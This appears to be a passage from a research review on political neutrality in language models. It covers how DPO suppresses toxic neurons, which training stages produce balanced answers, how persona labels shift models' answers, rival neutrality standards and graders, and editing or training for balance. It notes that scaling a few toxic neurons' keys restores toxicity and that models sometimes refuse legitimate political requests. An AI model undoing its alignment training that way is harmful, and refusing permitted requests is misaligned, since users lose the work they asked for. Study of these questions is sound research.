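The idea that alignment training leaves unwanted structure in place comes partly from work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has a key vector and a value vector. The better an activation matches the key, the more of the value vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Some value vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

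Training the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Small changes across many earlier neurons had moved the activations away from the toxic neurons' keys, so the toxic neurons added less toxic content. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10, the score returned to 0.458. For example, if training had lowered an activation's match with a key from 2 to 0.2, multiplying the key by 10 would bring the match back to 2, and the neuron would add as much toxic content as it did before training.

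Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later revised part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which examined four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else as it was before DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, and only 3% in Llama. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons lowered the activation's component along the toxic direction and the rest raised it, for a net reduction.

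Both studies support Tam's view that preference training can change behaviour without deleting what underlies it. Yang and colleagues add that the change can be spread very widely, so a search for the few features that training switched off may miss most of what it did. Subtracting a single direction was still fairly effective in their tests. Doing this with the toxicity probe's direction at Llama's last layer lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.335, about 63% of the reduction from DPO, although it damaged the model's text more than DPO did. However, toxicity is an easier target than political slant because less toxicity is always better, whereas a political score can overshoot neutrality.

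### Which stage of training makes answers balanced

Tam compares only the start and end of alignment training, so the comparison can't show which of Meta's methods produced the balanced answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout alignment training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed.

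Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and the result depended on the training examples. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. That share neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat models picked up neutrality from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides.

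Preference optimisation on a standard dataset then changed the answers less, and in the opposite direction. Three methods, including DPO, each lowered the share of neutral answers on abortion, immigration and climate change by 5 to 24 points. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express similar values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. Preference optimisation had a strong effect when the researchers built pairs with clearly contrasting values. Llama 3.1's balanced answers may therefore come largely from imitating balanced examples, although Meta's preference data could have contained such contrasts.

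Training a model to write balanced answers doesn't necessarily change which side it picks when it has to choose. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) tested OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. The aligned versions leaned the same way as the base model on the eight policy issues covered, differing only in how strongly they leaned. For instance, they all favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection.

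Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. Ceron and colleagues stress that the link between the data and the model's leaning is a correlation. Political documents made up less than 3% of either alignment dataset. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) covers a wider set of models and likewise finds that the larger aligned ones mostly score in the libertarian-left quadrant of a multiple-choice test.

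Forced-choice tests leave no room for a balanced answer, which may explain why these results appear to contradict Tam's. Tam suggests that the format itself may produce the left lean in such tests. The format seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because OLMo's choices stayed consistent across 72 versions of each statement and matched the slant of the training data. Alignment training may affect whether a model states a position more than it affects which position the model would state.

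### How far a prompt can move an aligned model

A prompt can change an aligned model's political answers without access to its activations. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, told seven aligned models to answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each description. The table shows the average shift for four of the models, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

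| Model | Economic, right label | Social, right label | Economic, left label | Social, left label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The two-word label "right-authoritarian" moved the Llama model that Tam studied by more than a fifth of the economic axis. The left-libertarian label had a smaller effect, probably in part because most of the invented people already gave left-libertarian answers without it. Qwen 2.5 7B moved right on economics when told to be left-libertarian, and further than when told to be right-authoritarian.

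Descriptions without an added label also affected the answers. People described as working in business tended to answer further to the right on economics, and those described as interested in history further to the left, although some of the original descriptions contained political words. Bernardelle and colleagues found that the business group's answers differed most on a few statements, such as ones about selling drinking water or treating land as a commodity.

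This is good evidence that alignment training leaves a model able to express a wide range of political views. It fits Tam's distinction between functional and structural neutrality, but it doesn't show that the labels work through the party direction at layer 18. Playing a right-wing character on request also doesn't make a model less neutral in its own answers.

Tam is more concerned about a model that infers a user's politics during a long conversation and adjusts its answers without being asked. The persona study doesn't test this, because its prompts specified whom the models should imitate and included no information about the user. Researchers could test it more closely by having users reveal their politics in passing and then ask ordinary open questions, and comparing the answers across users.

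## How people and graders judge whether answers are neutral

Comparing a model's answers requires a standard for what counts as neutral. Political scientists, journalists and AI developers have proposed several standards, which sometimes conflict. Editing a model's activations could help it meet some of them while making others harder to meet.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. An answer halfway between left and right is itself a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Valuing neutrality also means putting some values, such as tolerance and civility, ahead of others. Neutrality is technically difficult too, because people with political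 views write the training text and rate the answers. A model also picks its words partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer.

If the point about moderates is right, steering a model to the middle of a left–right scale makes it centrist, which is different from neutral. But Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it:

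| Applies to | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts instead | The answer may confuse or frustrate users |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
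| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | A labelled bias can still persuade |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets a similar answer | Answers ignore users' individual needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Answers match the user's own lean | Users hear less from the other side |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
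| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models that lean differently | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

Erasing information about a user's politics from a model's activations could support uniform neutrality, but it would make reflective neutrality impossible. Reasonable pluralism is harder to achieve with an edit. Steering might make a model more likely to present several views, but only if the model has already learned them.

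Some questions that touch on politics need a plain answer. Fisher and colleagues tested four models and wanted direct answers to questions about how to vote and about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives on 68.8% of the rights questions. On contested political questions, where the goal was to give several perspectives, GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and a small human check found 75% agreement.

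### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge neutrality by public approval. For each answer, they measure the average approval from each side of an issue, s₁ and s₂. They keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, where no other answer wins more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Of these, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. They call this maximum equal approval.

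The study covered 20 issues on which Americans' values conflict, and used a standard survey question to establish the two sides of each. The 10 questions per issue came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered every question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 US participants rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. Approval is scored from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

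| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's answers and the balanced answers both have a gap of 0.01, but both sides prefer the balanced ones, so Grok is not on the frontier on these averages. An edit that made a model's answers vaguer might also close the gap by lowering both sides' approval, and it would then fail this standard.

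When Stray and colleagues applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answers were the most neutral on 12 of the 20. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is mild approval, since 0.5 is the middle of the scale and 0.75 means "agree". The best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 with both sides, but it was harder to get approval from both sides on abortion and health care.

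Participants liked balanced answers slightly less than answers that took their own side. The average drop was under 10%, but it reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Only the balanced answers followed a fixed template, so comparing them with the default answers doesn't separate the effect of balance from the effect of format.

The participants' opinions divided mainly along liberal–conservative lines, but their views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to that divide. Editing a model along a single left–right direction might therefore do little to balance its answers on those issues.

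One objection is that people can approve of false claims. Stray and colleagues limit the study to questions of value, and they expect each side to mark down the other's misleading arguments, though they have not tested this. Another objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a minority as much weight as a majority, and that people often disagree about which side has more power.

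It can also be hard to decide who counts as a side. One proposal sets a number of positions, k, and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions, a group would need to be at least a quarter of the population.

### Expert rules for different kinds of question

Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relies on experts. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information. The experts settled on a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type and then applies different rules to each type. It therefore judges the prompt and the response together. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, give some of the rules:

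- If the user asks for an argument for one side, writing it is neutral and refusing is a failure.
- If the question contains a false or insulting premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.
- If the user asks what should happen, the model should present the positions without steering the user.

An essay that argues only for stricter gun laws passes if the user asked for one, but fails as an answer to "Should gun laws be stricter?" Ablation and constant steering apply the same edit to both prompts, so an edit strong enough to stop the model from taking sides on the question might also stop it from writing the essay.

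Two experts independently applied the rules to about 160 prompt–response pairs. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on which way the failures leaned was 0.65, just below Forum AI's target of 0.67. An AI judge reached an F1 of 0.86 against the final expert verdicts on neutrality. People and models can therefore apply the rules fairly consistently, though this doesn't establish that the rules are the right ones. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have set different standards. The full flowcharts are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine them.

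In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues ran the AI judge on four models' answers to 3,135 prompts:

| Model | Neutral answers | Lean of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

The last column leaves out failures with no clear lean. Even if all of GPT-5.5's failures had a clear lean, only about 24% of its answers would lean left and 1.5% right. A constant push to the right that was strong enough to correct the left-leaning answers would also affect the three-quarters of answers that had already passed.

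### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. OpenAI's aim is that a model's reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the slant of the question. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

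- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The reference answers, which were written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero either. Most bias appeared on emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions affected the models more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few questions are politically slanted.

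Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as persuasive essays for and against the same policy, across 150 topics and nine types of task. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair by choosing whether the first response is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives the third option a probability above 50%.

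| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

Two refusals could count as similarly helpful, which is one reason to measure refusals separately. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' system prompts (standing instructions), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

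GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs and agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so the two models would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response said little more than that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them. An edit that makes answers vaguer could therefore score well with GPT-5 and poorly with Claude.

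Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products and that AI graders need standards from experts. They support the second claim with a test of how well AI judges spot citations to poor sources. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a judge built with expert guidance scored 0.79, while two built without it scored 0.03 and 0.30. They did not run this comparison for neutrality, where the gap may be different.

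Anthropic reports that in its 2026 tests, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 generally performed similarly to its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

### Why balance requires political knowledge

Most of these standards require a model to understand politics. A model needs to know which arguments belong to each side to write a balanced answer. Forum AI's rules require it to recognise a loaded premise and argue for a side on request. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

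Stray and colleagues add that a model should present the strongest fair arguments for each side. People with firm views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, so a model could please one side by weakening the other's case, but that would be unfair. Stray and colleagues also reject the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade people.

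Perfectly erasing political lean could therefore leave a model unable to tell the two sides apart, which it must do to write a balanced answer. Suppose a model argues for one side in its first paragraph, chosen at random with equal odds, and then has to argue for the other. If its activations contained no information about which side it had taken, its choice of side for the second paragraph could not depend on the first, and half the answers would argue for the same side twice. A request for the conservative case against a policy would also fail, because the model could not tell which side the user wanted.

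Linear erasure is much weaker than this, so a model might still be able to write balanced answers afterwards. But the closer an edit comes to representational neutrality, the more it risks reducing output neutrality.

### Erasing only the user's party

An edit might be able to remove the model's guess about the user's party while keeping its knowledge of the parties. This would support uniform neutrality and OpenAI's aim that answers should not change with the slant of the question. It would not guarantee balance, because an answer that is the same for everyone can still be biased, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

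The two kinds of information may be hard to separate. Suppose the first number in an activation records the user's party and the second records whose view the question is about, with +1 for Republican and −1 for Democratic. Both parties have equally many users, and 80% of questions are about the user's own side. If someone fits LEACE to these activations to erase the user's party, it changes them as follows:

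| User | View asked about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| Republican | Democratic | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| Democrat | Republican | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| Democrat | Democratic | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

In the most common cases, the first and last rows, the magnitude of the second number falls from 1 to 0.4, so the model has a weaker signal of whose view to discuss. Anyone who knows which view the question is about can still read the user's party, which is another case of conditional leakage.

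One could solve the problem in this example by fitting the eraser on questions in which users from both parties ask about both sides equally often. The edit would then set the first number to 0 and leave the second unchanged. But a real model may not represent the two separately. Kim and colleagues' probes, trained on politicians' names, also predicted the slant of news outlets, which suggests that one direction may represent the politics of many people and organisations. Deleting it would then affect how the model represents both the user's party and the views under discussion.

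Some useful facts about a user, such as the state they live in, are also clues to their party. Fisher and colleagues give "Where can I register to vote?" as an example of a question that deserves a helpful answer in both liberal and conservative states. The correct answer depends on the state.

### Training on the answers

Another approach is to reward a model for balanced answers and let its internal representations adjust. In a study summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt could make many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) went further by changing the model's weights.

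They focus on bias that becomes visible only when someone compares answers. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called a "blanket attack" on Islam, and offered a narrower critique. To measure this, Phan and colleagues give a model matching prompts about subjects with similar roles on the two sides, such as Obama and Reagan. They calculate two scores:

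- Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers treat their subjects alike in framing and tone. An AI judge compares them using a list of 38 techniques, such as selective evidence.
- Helpfulness consistency measures whether each answer engages fully with the request.

A model can do well on the first score and badly on the second if it hedges every answer, or the reverse if it enthusiastically argues whatever the user requests.

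The training method uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. On some prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. On the others, an AI judge compares the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, then scores it from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A score of 3 earns the highest reward. The method multiplies this reward by a second one for helpfulness rather than adding them, so a balanced refusal that earned 0 for helpfulness would get no reward.

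Phan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.5 judged them in the final tests. The last column uses Anthropic's paired requests, which differ substantially in wording from the training prompts.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
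| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

On all three measures, the trained model did better than every leading model tested. Prompting was less effective. Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness made Claude models more consistent in sentiment but less consistent in helpfulness, by about the same amount.

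The table also shows how much a result depends on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness but only 38% for sentiment consistency, and 74.8% of its answers passed as neutral on NewsBench. A claim that an edit has made a model neutral therefore means little without the name of the test.

This kind of training avoids some of the difficulties of editing activations. It can teach a model to respond differently to different kinds of requests and, like DPO, it does not directly push the model to forget what it knows about the parties.

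However, the result depends on the examples that define the two sides. AI models wrote these examples, and if the left-leaning ones were milder than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would lean right and the trained model would learn that lean as "balanced". Phan and colleagues checked for such asymmetry but have not tried examples written by people. They also trained only one model, on mainly American topics, and tested only single answers, so they would miss a model that picks up a user's politics during a long conversation and gradually becomes less helpful to one side.
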